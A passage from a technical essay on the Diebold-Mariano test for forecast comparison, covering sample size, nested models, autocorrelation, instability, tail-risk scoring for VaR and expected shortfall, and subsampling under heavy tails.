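T ≈ 7.8 × (standard deviation of the differential / mean differential)².

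If the differentials are correlated over time, the evaluator should replace the standard deviation with the square root of the long-run variance.

In the inflation example, the standard deviation was 0.85 and the mean was 0.12, so the test needs about 390 forecasts. Collecting them at one per quarter would take almost a century. With the 200 forecasts assumed earlier, the power is only about 52% if the true difference is 0.12.

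The test needs far fewer forecasts when the differential varies less. In the earlier simulation, forecaster C overstated the standard deviation of the noise by half, and its expected CRPS was 5% worse than the ideal forecaster's. The CRPS differential has a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of about 0.092, so about 85 independent forecasts are enough. The inflation example needed far more even though its percentage gap was larger, at 7%, so the percentage gap alone doesn't determine how many forecasts the test needs.

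In the worked example with 100 forecasts, the formula gives a required sample of about 125 forecasts with the ordinary variance, which ignores correlation between the loss differentials, and about 225 with the rectangular estimate of the long-run variance, which accounts for it. Halving the mean differential would quadruple either number.

These calculations require a guess at the true difference. The evaluator can estimate the standard deviation from earlier data, but should set the difference to the smallest one that would matter to a user, because the observed difference may be large by chance.

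### What a rejection and a non-rejection mean

If the assumptions hold, a rejection is evidence that one forecaster has a lower expected loss under the chosen scoring rule in conditions like those of the test period. It doesn't show that the better forecaster is calibrated, since both may be overconfident, or that the difference is large enough to matter. With 10,000 independent forecasts and a standard deviation of 200 MW for the CRPS differential, the test would usually reject for a true difference of only 6 MW.

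A confidence interval shows the size of the difference and its uncertainty. In the worked example, the rectangular estimate gives a standard error of 0.027, so the 95% interval for the mean differential runs from −0.003 to 0.103. The data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a difference twice the observed one.

A non-rejection therefore doesn't establish that two forecasters are equally good. *Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) used the test to compare machine-learning and traditional forecasts of US inflation, with just over 200 monthly forecasts at each horizon. At six months, comparing gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, with the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, gave a statistic of −1.671 and a p-value of 0.097. The difference in average loss is not significant at the 5% level, but its 95% interval extends to about 2.2 times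 the observed difference in one direction and only about 0.2 times that difference past zero in the other.

To argue that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, the evaluator needs to set a tolerance in advance and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it. If a grid operator considers CRPS differences below 10 MW unimportant, an interval from −4 to 7 MW supports treating the forecasters as equivalent. An interval from −40 to 70 MW is too wide to support that, although the Diebold-Mariano test fails to reject equal accuracy in both cases.

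## When the forecasts come from fitted models or the ranking changes over time

Researchers often run the Diebold-Mariano test on what economists call pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts, which are made after the fact from historical data. They split the historical record in two, fit each model to the first part, forecast the next observation, add that observation to the data and repeat until the record ends. In *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann describe comparing models this way as perhaps the most popular application of forecast comparisons.

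### Forecasts or models

Diebold objects that the test was meant to compare forecasts, not models. Researchers can compare models with methods that fit both to the whole record. The F test, for example, checks whether extra predictors improve a regression's fit by more than chance would. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures fit and subtracts a penalty for each parameter to guard against overfitting. Splitting the record discards data, so it usually gives a weaker comparison. Diebold sees a limited role for pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts in showing when a model did well, such as during recessions. Even then, researchers should use the figures available at the time, because statistical agencies later revise most macroeconomic data.

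Hansen and Timmermann reply that trying many models is less likely to produce a spurious success in an out-of-sample test than in an in-sample one. Suppose a regression has k useless predictors and errors with variance 1. On average, fitting it lowers the sum of squared errors by k in the data used for fitting but raises it by k in new data of the same size. In their simulations, a researcher tried all 4,845 regressions that use four of 20 useless predictors. The best of them beat the true model by a set margin on new data about 5% of the time, which is as often as a single regression chosen in advance reaches that margin on the data used to fit it.

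This protection is limited, because researchers can also try different dates for splitting the record. Hansen and Timmermann report that doing so can more than quadruple a 5% false rejection rate. They recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results.

### When the smaller model is true

Two models are nested if the smaller one is a special case of the larger one. Suppose the outcome is pure noise, ε, with variance 1. The smaller model always forecasts zero. The larger one forecasts b̂x, where x is a useless predictor with mean 0 and variance 1, and b̂ is a coefficient estimated from R earlier observations. The true coefficient is zero, but the estimate is typically off by 1/√R. With squared error as the loss, the differential is

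d = ε² − (ε − b̂x)² = 2b̂xε − b̂²x².

The first term averages zero and the second averages about −1/R, so the larger model has the higher expected loss. With R = 100, its expected loss is about 1.01, compared with 1 for the smaller model.

As R grows, b̂ approaches zero and the two forecasts converge. The differential and its variance both shrink to zero, which violates the test's assumption of a positive variance. Estimation error usually matters little because it is small compared with the standard error of the average differential, but here the standard error shrinks too. Over P forecasts made with the same b̂, the average differential is about −b̂² and its standard error is about 2|b̂|/√P, so the DM statistic is centered on −|b̂|√P/2 instead of zero. If P equals R, DM averages about −0.4 and exceeds 1.96 only 1.1% of the time instead of 2.5%. The test therefore tends to miss small advantages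 of the larger model.

Kenneth West showed in 1996 how estimation error affects tests of this kind. For non-nested models, the error has no effect in large samples if the researcher uses the same loss to fit the models and to score them. For nested models, Todd Clark and Michael McCracken (2001) derived the distributions that replace the normal one. The critical values depend on whether the researcher estimates the coefficients once, over a moving window or over a growing one.

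Clark and West (2007) instead adjusted the differential by adding the squared gap between the two forecasts. In the example this squared gap is b̂²x², so the adjusted differential is 2b̂xε, which averages zero when the predictor is useless. But the adjusted test no longer shows which forecasts were better. If the true coefficient is 0.05 and R is 100, the adjusted differential averages +0.005, which favors the larger model, even though its forecasts have an expected loss 0.0075 higher than the smaller model's. Hansen and Timmermann add that adjusting the test in favor of larger models weakens its protection against trying many of them.

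The same problem arises when neither model contains the other. Two models may use different predictors, none of which has any value, or only the predictors they share may matter. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, propose a test that doesn't require the researcher to know whether this is the case. It adds artificial noise to the statistic, which in simplified form becomes

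(√P · d̄ + ηz) / √(V + η²),

where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, V is the estimated long-run variance and η is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the differentials vary substantially, the noise hardly matters. If their variance vanishes, the noise dominates and the statistic is still approximately normal. The researcher calculates η from the data, balancing the loss of power against errors in size.

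The table shows how often tests at the 5% level rejected equal accuracy in their simulations. Both versions used a Bartlett-type variance estimate.

| Models | R, P | Usual test | With added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good, no useful predictors | 100, 300 | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Equally good, different useful predictors | 300, 300 | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| One better | 100, 100 | 94.8% | 77.5% |
| One better | 100, 300 | 100.0% | 98.8% |

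The added noise makes the size more accurate but reduces power in small samples. It also lets two researchers with the same data reach different conclusions. When the models overlap completely, the result depends only on the random draw, and 5% of researchers will reject. Corradi and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, which is to repeat the draw several times and reject only if the test rejects every time. This makes the test very conservative for overlapping models.

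### Testing the method, estimation error included

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White (2006) changed the hypothesis instead of the statistic. They test whether the two forecasting methods do equally well with their estimated coefficients, rather than whether the predictor's true coefficient, b, is zero. In the example, the larger model's expected advantage is about b² − 1/R, so their hypothesis is that b² = 1/R. With 100 observations, the larger model forecasts better only if b is above 0.1 in absolute value. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, note that a forecaster is better off ignoring a predictor whose effect is real but small.

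The researcher estimates each model from a window of fixed length, such as the latest 100 observations, so that estimation error doesn't disappear in large samples. The two forecasts then never converge, and the variance of the loss differential stays positive even for nested models. The researcher can therefore use the ordinary DM statistic.

Giacomini and White also proposed a conditional test of whether variables known when the forecasts were made predict which method will do better. The researcher multiplies the differential by each chosen variable and tests whether all the resulting averages are zero. Suppose forecaster A's expected CRPS is 20 MW lower than B's on days forecast to be cold and 20 MW higher on days forecast to be mild, which are equally common. Their average losses are equal, so there is no difference for the ordinary test to detect. The conditional test can detect the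 pattern if one of the variables indicates a cold forecast, and the grid operator can then use A when cold is forecast and B otherwise. Diebold suggests a similar extension, regressing the differential on such variables as well as a constant.

In *Diverging tests of equal predictive ability*, McCracken (2020) objected that a fixed amount of estimation data can make the test fail. Coroneo and Iacone explain that in McCracken's example the differentials keep depending on the first observations, so their average never settles at its expected value. In the regression example, suppose b is 0.1 and the researcher estimates it once from 100 observations, so the two methods are about equally good before estimation. If the estimate happens to be 0.25, the larger model's expected loss is 0.0125 higher for every later forecast. With enough forecasts the test will reject, even though the hypothesis about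 the methods is true. The estimate affects every later differential, as the coin toss did in the earlier example.

Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann (2020) raised a different objection, that Giacomini and White's null hypothesis may be impossible, in which case rejecting it reveals little. According to Corradi and colleagues, Zhu and Timmermann showed that the null can't hold with a moving window unless observations further apart than the window's length are independent. Even independence may not be enough for the conditional version. In the regression example, a researcher who knows the current estimate expects the next differential to be b² − (b̂ − b)², which is almost never zero because b̂ would have to be exactly 0 or 2b.

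The hypothesis of equal average loss is easier to defend. It can hold exactly in the example. A moving window avoids the problem with a single estimate, because old observations keep dropping out and the estimation errors average out over a long test. A researcher can also limit the conditional test to a few variables, such as the cold-day indicator, instead of using everything known at the time.

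### Differentials that drift for long periods

Even with a sound hypothesis, the test can fail if the differentials are highly autocorrelated. Suppose their autocorrelation is 0.9 at lag 1, 0.81 at lag 2 and so on. The long-run variance is then 19 times the ordinary variance. With a bandwidth of 10, the Bartlett estimator would give only 7.3 times the ordinary variance, even with the true autocovariances, because it captures too little of the correlation. This makes the standard error much too small, and larger critical values only partly correct for this.

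Coroneo and Iacone simulated this with an outcome that was the sum of a constant, a persistent predictor and noise. One forecaster used the predictor alone as the forecast, and the other used the constant alone. The table shows how often the fixed-b test, with a bandwidth of 10 and 100 forecasts, rejected at the 5% level. In the last column, the first forecaster's expected squared error was lower by 1, the variance of the noise.

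| Predictor's autocorrelation | Equally accurate | First forecaster better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.9 | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 | 64.5% | 64.1% |

At an autocorrelation of 0.9, the test rejects more often when the forecasters are equally accurate than when one is better. At 0.99 it rejects about two thirds of the time in both cases, so the result is almost useless for telling them apart. Setting the bandwidth to 100 lowers the false rejection rate at 0.9 to 13.6%, but also lowers the power at 0.5 from 82.6% to 62.9%.

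Their inflation example shows the loss of power. One quarter ahead, the statistical model's mean squared error was 0.135, less than a tenth of the 1.418 for the constant 2% forecast. But there were only 44 quarters, and the losses of the constant forecast were very persistent. The fixed-m test with two waves gave a statistic of 2.14, below its critical value of 2.78. With three waves the statistic was 2.56, just above the critical value of 2.45. Two quarters ahead, neither version rejected equal accuracy.

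Coroneo and Iacone don't propose a new statistic. The unit root test they recommend as a first check also has little power in small samples, so a failure to reject is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the loss differentials have a unit root.

With much longer records, researchers can model the persistence directly. Kruse, Leschinski and Will (2016), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory*, study differentials whose autocorrelations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite. A parameter d, between 0 and 0.5, measures this long memory. The standard error of the average shrinks in proportion to T^(d − 0.5) instead of T^(−0.5). If d is 0.4, halving the standard error takes 1,024 times as many forecasts instead of four times as many.

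Kruse and colleagues show that differentials can inherit long memory from the outcome or from the forecasts, especially if the forecasts are biased. They prove that the usual test's false rejection rate then approaches 100% as the sample grows. In their simulations with only 50 forecasts and d = 0.4, the usual test rejected about 65% of true null hypotheses, and a fixed-b version rejected about 40%.

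They examine two corrections, both of which start by estimating d. The first uses d to rescale the statistic and the variance estimate so that normal critical values apply again. The second keeps the fixed-b statistic but uses critical values that depend on d. Both still rejected the null hypothesis somewhat too often in simulations with 250 forecasts.

For forecasts of stock market volatility, the usual tests favored models that included the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. With the repaired tests, this advantage was not statistically significant in most cases. But treating sudden price jumps separately from other price movements still significantly improved forecasts at short horizons.

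### Forecasters who swap places

Two forecasters can have the same average loss even if each was better for part of the period. Suppose A's expected loss is 10 MW lower than B's for 100 days and 10 MW higher for the next 100. The expected average differential is zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test will usually find no significant difference. But B is ahead by the end, which matters to an operator choosing a forecaster for the following month.

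Giacomini and Barbara Rossi (2010) proposed the fluctuation test for this situation. The evaluator moves a window of k forecasts through the record and calculates for each position

√k × (average differential in the window) / σ̂,

where σ̂ is the square root of the long-run variance estimated from the whole record. The test uses the largest absolute value. Because it searches over many windows, its critical value is higher than 1.96. For windows that cover 30% of the record, it is 3.01 at the 5% level. In the example, such a window has 60 days. If σ̂ is 18 MW, the statistic averages 10 × √60/18 = 4.3 for a window that lies within either half, so the test will usually reject.

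The evaluator must choose the window length in advance. A short window can reveal brief changes, but Giacomini and Rossi found that the test's size became unreliable when the window covered only a tenth of the record. A long window can mix periods in which different forecasters were ahead.

The fluctuation test can also miss an episode that lasts only one or two quarters. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, show that a single enormous error can hide an otherwise clear advantage. Suppose one differential is D and the other T − 1 are negligible. The average is then D/T and the variance is about D²/T, so the standard error is also about D/T. The DM statistic is therefore about 1, however large D is.

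They suggest two alternatives. If the evaluator knows when the episode occurred, the S test, adapted from work by Donald Andrews, checks whether the differential at that time was unusually far from its average compared with other dates. If the date is unknown, the MAX procedure checks whether the largest squared differential falls in a later monitoring period rather than an earlier training period. If nothing has changed and the monitoring period contains four of 80 forecasts, the largest squared differential falls there about 5% of the time.

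The table shows how often each method detected a difference in simulations with 80 forecasts. Both forecasters observed a predictor with noise, and the second forecaster's noise had a higher variance on the dates shown.

| Dates with extra noise | Noise variance | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | Doubled | 92.5% | 65.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Last 20 | Four times | 54.7% | 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
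| Last one | Eight times | 3.4% | 2.1% | 67.2% | 60.9% |

Each method works best for the kind of difference it was designed to find, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

Iacone and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing the Survey of Professional Forecasters' estimates of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP with a forecast of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's typical error was 22% of the benchmark's, and the DM statistic was −7.27. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio to 16%, because the survey tracked the Covid-19 shock far better. But the DM statistic lost significance, shrinking to −1.92, and the fluctuation test no longer rejected equal accuracy.

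They recommend leaving such brief periods out of the main test. This is reasonable if the evaluator also reports results for the excluded quarters, which may matter most to users. But an evaluator who decides what to exclude after seeing the losses can remove the quarters that hurt a favored forecaster.

### Should a test choose the forecast?

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that significance tests are unsuitable for choosing a forecast. A forecaster has to use some model, and a test that fails to reject equal accuracy doesn't show which one to use. Researchers often keep the simpler model unless the test rejects it. Kunst sees no general reason for this preference, since a more complex model is usually not much harder to run. He also considers it implausible from the start that two different models would be exactly equally accurate.

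Comparing out-of-sample errors already penalizes needless complexity, because estimation noise makes the larger model's forecasts worse. Adding a significance test penalizes complexity a second time. Costantini and Kunst compare this with the AIC, which adds a parameter whenever it would be significant at about the 16% level in a large sample, a much weaker requirement than a 5% test.

This caution can keep an operator with the worse forecaster. Suppose a new forecaster's true advantage is one standard error of the average loss differential. An operator who picks the forecaster with the lower average loss chooses the new one 84% of the time, while one who switches only if a two-sided 5% test rejects in the new one's favor does so 17% of the time.

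Kunst's own simulations partly answer his criticism. He generated short series from models with two coefficients and used three rules to choose between simpler and more complex models. Adding the Diebold-Mariano test generally gave more accurate forecasts than choosing by mean squared error alone. The test mostly kept the default model, which had only one coefficient and so was less affected by estimation noise. Choosing by AIC was better still when the series were strongly persistent. These results depend on having a good default, and each test used only ten forecasts.

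The Diebold-Mariano test is easier to defend as a check on a claim than as a rule for choosing a forecaster. A researcher who claims that a new method is more accurate should show that luck is an unlikely explanation. An operator who can switch forecasters at no cost should usually pick the one with the lower average loss, even if the difference isn't significant. If switching is expensive, the operator should compare the cost with the likely savings, using the confidence interval for the average loss differential to estimate those savings.

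## When a few observations decide the comparison

The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the average loss differential is approximately normal. This assumption can fail even when the differentials are uncorrelated and the ranking never changes. In comparisons of very wide intervals or extreme quantiles, almost all the evidence comes from a few misses. With some financial data, a few very large losses outweigh all the others, however long the record is.

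### Misses as the effective sample size

Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 8,000 MW and a standard deviation of 500 MW. One forecaster issues the correct 99% interval, from 6,712 to 9,288 MW. Another issues an interval 15% narrower, from 6,905 to 9,095 MW. For a 99% interval, the interval score is the width plus 200 times the distance by which demand falls outside the interval.

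If demand is inside both intervals, neither incurs a penalty, so the narrower interval's score is better by the difference in widths, 386 MW, which could be calculated the day before. The outcome affects the score difference only when it falls outside at least one interval. If demand is 9,200 MW, only the narrower interval misses, by 105 MW, and its score is 21,000 − 386 = 20,614 MW worse, enough to cancel its gains from 53 days when demand is inside both intervals.

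Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, treats the number of misses, rather than the number of forecasts, as the effective sample size. If the forecasts are correct, only about 100 of 10,000 outcomes fall outside their 99% intervals. Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, no test can reliably identify the better one without a certain number of misses. That number depends on how much the forecasts differ in quality, but hardly at all on the level of the intervals. For a comparable difference in quality, an evaluator therefore needs about ten times as many 99% intervals as 90% intervals.

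In the demand example, the narrower interval's expected score is about 305 MW worse, and the differential has a standard deviation of about 4,650 MW. By the earlier formula, 80% power requires about 1,800 days, or five years. The narrower interval would miss about 52 times in that period.

### Why the test favors the narrower interval

Suppose an evaluator has 250 days of these forecasts and demand never leaves the narrower interval. The narrower interval's score minus the wider one's is −386 MW every day. Because this difference never varies, its variance is zero and the DM statistic is minus infinity. The evaluator would conclude from the test that the narrower interval is better, although the data contain no evidence about how often or how far demand falls outside it. If the widths change from day to day, the variance is no longer zero, but it reflects only those changes, so the statistic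 is still very large in magnitude.

The test can still strongly favor the worse forecaster when the sample contains a few misses. Suppose the narrower interval misses three times, by 50 MW each time, when about seven misses would be expected. The average differential is −266 MW with a standard error of 69 MW, so DM is −3.86, in favor of the narrower interval. The average and the variance both rise with the number of misses, which exaggerates the statistic when misses are few and shrinks it when they are many, so the test favors the narrower interval too easily.

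Coelho measured this bias in 1,000 simulations of each case. The narrower interval was 15% narrower than the correct one, and the wider interval was chosen to have the same expected score. Outcomes were normal in one design and, in the other, followed a heavy-tailed t distribution with a volatility known to both forecasters. A 5% test should favor each forecaster 2.5% of the time. The table shows how often each test favored the narrower interval. The last column is for a bootstrap version, explained below.

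| Outcomes | Level | Forecasts | Expected misses | Diebold-Mariano | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99% | 250 | 7 | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Normal | 95% | 250 | 24 | 6.3% | 0.9% |
| Normal | 99% | 1,000 | 29 | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Heavy-tailed | 99% | 250 | 4 | 18.6% | 6.4% |
| Heavy-tailed | 99% | 1,000 | 16 | 8.9% | 1.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 90% | 250 | 35 | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Heavy-tailed | 99% | 4,000 | 63 | 5.2% | 2.9% |

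The error rate was above 5%, twice the nominal 2.5%, in every case with fewer than 25 expected misses. With heavy-tailed outcomes, it was also above 5% in cases with 31, 35 and 63 expected misses, so 25 is only a rough threshold. In every case, the test favored the wider interval at most 2.8% of the time.

The test gains no useful power from these false rejections. Coelho proves that when misses are unlikely to occur at all, any test that controls its error rate will almost never declare the narrower interval better, even if it is. The Diebold-Mariano test declares the narrower interval better almost every time, whichever forecaster is better.

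### Repairing the critical values

The 1997 correction and the fixed-smoothing test barely help. For 250 normal outcomes and 99% intervals, they lower the 12.0% rate to 11.9% and 10.8%, respectively. Both allow for error in the variance estimate, but the main problem here is that the differentials are skewed, with most slightly favoring the narrower interval and a few heavily favoring the wider one.

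The bootstrap-t test estimates this skewness from the data. The evaluator draws 250 differentials at random, with replacement, from the 250 observed, and calculates how many standard errors the new average is from the original one. Repeating this many times (499 in Coelho's simulations) gives a distribution that replaces the normal one. The test rejects equal accuracy if the original DM statistic is below the 2.5th percentile of this distribution or above the 97.5th. If the differentials are correlated over time, the evaluator should draw blocks of consecutive days instead of single days.

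Bootstrap-t favored the narrower interval at most 3.6% of the time in every case except the one with four expected misses. Resampling can't add misses that the sample lacks, so the method isn't guaranteed to be reliable in small samples. When misses were plentiful, its power was similar to the ordinary test's. At sample sizes chosen to give about 80% power, bootstrap-t detected the worse forecaster 68% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 84% for the ordinary test.

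Coelho also checked the ordinary test on real data, using six conformal methods and seven datasets that included electricity prices and road traffic. He compared the sign of each significant result from the first half of a record with the sign of the average difference in the second half. The signs matched for all significant results with 80% intervals, but for only 90% of those with 99% intervals. Every dataset had at least several thousand forecasts, so a long record doesn't guarantee enough misses.

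### Expected shortfall

Bank regulators face the same problem when they compare risk models. The VaR is a loss threshold and doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond it. Expected shortfall (ES) does, because it is the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 2.5%. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, the 2.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the 1% VaR of 2.33. With heavier tails, the ES is larger relative to the VaR.

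An evaluator can't score ES forecasts on their own. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, cites Tilmann Gneiting's result that no loss function has its lowest expected value exactly at the true ES. A small example shows why, with ES as the average of the worst half of losses. The ES is 1 for a loss that always equals 1, and also for a loss that equals 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If such a loss function existed, a forecast of 1 would have the lowest expected value in both cases, and therefore also when a coin toss decides between them. But the ES of that mixture is 1.25.

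A score for VaR and ES together avoids this obstacle. Let L be the loss, V the VaR forecast and E the ES forecast, all measured as positive losses, with τ the level. Coelho uses a score from a family that Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel published in 2016:

[V + max(L − V, 0)/τ] / E + ln E − 1

Let M be the expected value of the square bracket. M is lowest when V is the true VaR, and its lowest value is the true ES. The expected score is M/E + ln E − 1, which is lowest at E = M. The best report is therefore the true VaR and the true ES.

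If the loss is below V, the score is V/E + ln E − 1, which the evaluator knows in advance. A model with lower forecasts of both VaR and ES then gets a lower score, so an uneventful year favors the less conservative model, just as it favors the narrower interval.

### Wrong-sign results for bank risk models

Bauer simulated returns with changing volatility and heavy tails, then compared the true model with one that had the right volatility but assumed a normal distribution. The table shows how often a test at the 5% level favored each model, first with scores for VaR alone and then with joint scores for VaR and ES.

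| Level | Days | VaR: right model | VaR: wrong model | Joint: right model | Joint: wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% | 34.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 251 | 26.9% | 0.1% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2,500 | 72.7% | 0.0% | 78.9% | 0.0% |

With a year of 1% VaR forecasts, a significant result was about twenty times as likely to favor the wrong model as the right one. Joint scoring helped once there were several years of data.

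The results are better at the 10% level partly because the normal model errs in the opposite direction there. Its 1% VaR is too low, at 2.33 standard deviations instead of 2.65, but its 10% VaR is too high, at 1.28 instead of 1.08. The test favors the less conservative forecast, which at the 10% level comes from the right model.

In a simpler simulation with independent returns, Bauer considered a bank that reports its 2.5% VaR as its 1% VaR. The Diebold-Mariano test favored the true forecast over the bank's only 5.1% of the time after one year and 37.4% after 1,000 days. Kupiec's test would detect the same bank about 44% of the time after one year. That test needs only the bank's high miss rate, while the Diebold-Mariano result depends on how the penalty for those misses compares with the benefit of a lower VaR on every other day.

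Bauer warns against using either normal or bootstrapped critical values for extreme quantiles with less than about two years of data. Coelho's better results for bootstrap-t are compatible with this warning, because a correct 1% VaR has two or three misses a year, fewer than in any of Coelho's simulated cases.

Coelho found the same bias in real markets. Six models forecast the VaR and ES of seven stock indices, using data from January 2000 to September 2026. Coelho compared every pair of models in separate 250-day windows, then checked whether each significant result agreed with the ranking on all the other days. At the 2.5% level, the typical window had nine days on which the loss exceeded at least one of the two VaR forecasts.

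The test was significant in 18% of the comparisons, and 73% of those results favored the less conservative model. Data from the other days contradicted 18.4% of the results favoring the less conservative model, but only 6.9% of those favoring the more conservative one. This gap of 11.5 percentage points is uncertain because the same market shocks affect many comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 19.7 points. At the 1% significance level, the contradiction rates were 21.1% and 10.5%, and the interval for the gap starts at zero.

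A block version of bootstrap-t removed most of the bias at the 2.5% level, where only 51% of its significant results favored the less conservative model. Data from the other days contradicted 12.9% of those results and 9.5% of the ones favoring the more conservative model. At the 1% level, the contradiction rates were still far apart, at 14.2% and 6.3%.

Coelho proves that, whatever test the evaluator uses, data alone can show that a less conservative ES forecast is worse, but never that it is better. A loss too rare to appear in the sample could be large enough to reverse the ranking. A regulator who wants to reward a lower ES forecast therefore has to assume something about the largest possible losses.

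### When the variance is infinite

The bias from rare misses shrinks as misses accumulate. More data doesn't help if the differentials have infinite variance.

The tail index, κ, describes how quickly extreme values become rare. If the probability of a value larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−κ), doubling x divides that probability by 2^κ. A lower κ means heavier tails. The variance is finite only if κ is above 2, and the mean only if κ is above 1. (At exactly 2 or 1, the answer depends on finer details.)

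Squaring an error halves its tail index. The squared error exceeds x when the error exceeds √x in size, and the probability of this falls as x^(−κ/2). Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026) give an example from stock markets in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*. If returns have a tail index of 3, as some researchers argue, their squares have an index of 1.5. Volatility measures add up squared returns, so the squared errors of volatility forecasts may have an index of only 0.75, and their mean would then be infinite.

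Subtracting one squared error from another can undo the halving. For point forecasts a and b,

(y − a)² − (y − b)² = (b − a)(2y − a − b).

The y² terms cancel, so if a and b are fixed, the differential grows only in proportion to y and has the same tail index as the outcome. The differential's tail index can still be half the outcome's if the gap between the forecasts is also heavy-tailed and tends to be large on the same days as the outcome. Volatility forecasts can behave this way. Yamashita (2021), in *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, estimated tail indices below or around 2 for loss differentials from published comparisons of such forecasts.

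As the sample grows, each observation's share of the total becomes negligible if the variance is finite, but the few largest values continue to dominate both the average and its standard error if the variance is infinite. Frederiksen and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-variance case, the test statistic approaches a ratio of two dependent, non-normal variables instead of a normal distribution. The ratio can be strongly skewed if most of the extreme differentials have the same sign because, as with rare misses, most samples contain too few of the extreme values that would bring the average back to zero.

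The paper simulates autocorrelated differentials with a true mean of zero. In the skewed cases, 90% of the extreme values were positive. The table shows how often 5% tests, including a subsampling test that the paper proposes as a remedy, rejected the true null hypothesis.

| Extremes | Tail index | Diebold-Mariano, 1,000 forecasts | Diebold-Mariano, 100,000 | Subsampling, 1,000 | Subsampling, 100,000 |
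|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1.1 | 4.9% | 3.0% | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| Skewed | 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| Skewed | 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| Skewed | 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| Skewed | 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

In the worst case, the usual test rejected about 70% of true null hypotheses at every sample size. Heavy tails alone don't cause this, since the test's rejection rate stayed close to 5% or below in the symmetric case.

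### Subsampling step by step

Subsampling takes its critical values from shorter stretches of the same record. Frederiksen and colleagues use these steps for n differentials:

1. Divide the sum of the differentials by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Choose a block length of about 1.5√n. For 1,000 forecasts, this is 47.
3. Calculate the same ratio for every block of consecutive forecasts: 1 to 47, 2 to 48 and so on, which gives 954 blocks.
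4. Find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the block ratios.
5. Reject equal accuracy if the ratio for the whole record is outside that range.

If the null hypothesis is true and the blocks are long enough, the ratio has roughly the same distribution in a block as in the whole record. This holds whether or not the variance is finite, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the tail index. The evaluator doesn't need the long-run variance either, because each block has the same kind of autocorrelation as the full record. If one forecaster is better, the ratio grows with the number of forecasts, so in a long enough record it falls outside the range of ratios from the short blocks.

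The block length still matters in practice, and Yamashita proposes choosing it from the estimated tail thickness and asymmetry. With the simple rule of 1.5√n, subsampling rejected half of the true null hypotheses in the skewed case with a tail index of 1.1 and 1,000 forecasts. When the variance was finite, subsampling had about as much power overall as the usual test.

The choice of test changed the conclusions in a comparison of ten methods for forecasting the 5% VaR of the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar. Frederiksen and colleagues used 6,333 daily returns from 2000 to 2025 and scored the forecasts by pinball loss. By the Diebold-Mariano test, a GARCH model was better than all nine other methods. In this model, each day's variance depends on the previous day's variance and squared return. With subsampling, the test no longer rejected equal accuracy between the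 GARCH model and any of three simple methods based on the latest 125, 250 or 500 days. By the subsampled test, the GARCH model was still better than several more complex ones.

For the 500-day method, the loss differentials had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the most extreme ones counted against the simple method. The DM statistic was 3.76, well above the critical value of 1.96, but the subsampling ratio was 5.23, inside its range of −2.09 to 6.29.

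Skewed tails may not fully explain this change. In the simulations, mostly positive extremes push the statistic below zero, but here the range extends much further above zero than below. Long periods in which the simple method kept losing would produce such a range, because the ratio in step 1 isn't adjusted for autocorrelation and the critical values have to account for it instead. The original evidence was therefore weaker than it looked, but this result doesn't show that the simple methods are as good.

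### What this implies for the CRPS

None of these experiments compared forecasters by CRPS, so the conclusions below come from the score's formula rather than from tests on data.

Rare misses are less of a problem for the ordinary CRPS, because every outcome affects the differential, even one near the center of both forecasts. The threshold-weighted CRPS loses this advantage if no outcome exceeds the threshold.

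The CRPS also gives some protection against infinite variance. When the outcome y is far above both forecasts, each forecaster's score is approximately y minus a constant, so y cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. This approximation follows from a formula in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019).

The threshold form gives an exact limit. At each threshold x, the difference between the two squared gaps is

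(F₁(x) − F₂(x)) × (F₁(x) + F₂(x) − 2·1{y ≤ x}).

The second factor is always between −2 and 2, so

|d| ≤ 2 ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx.

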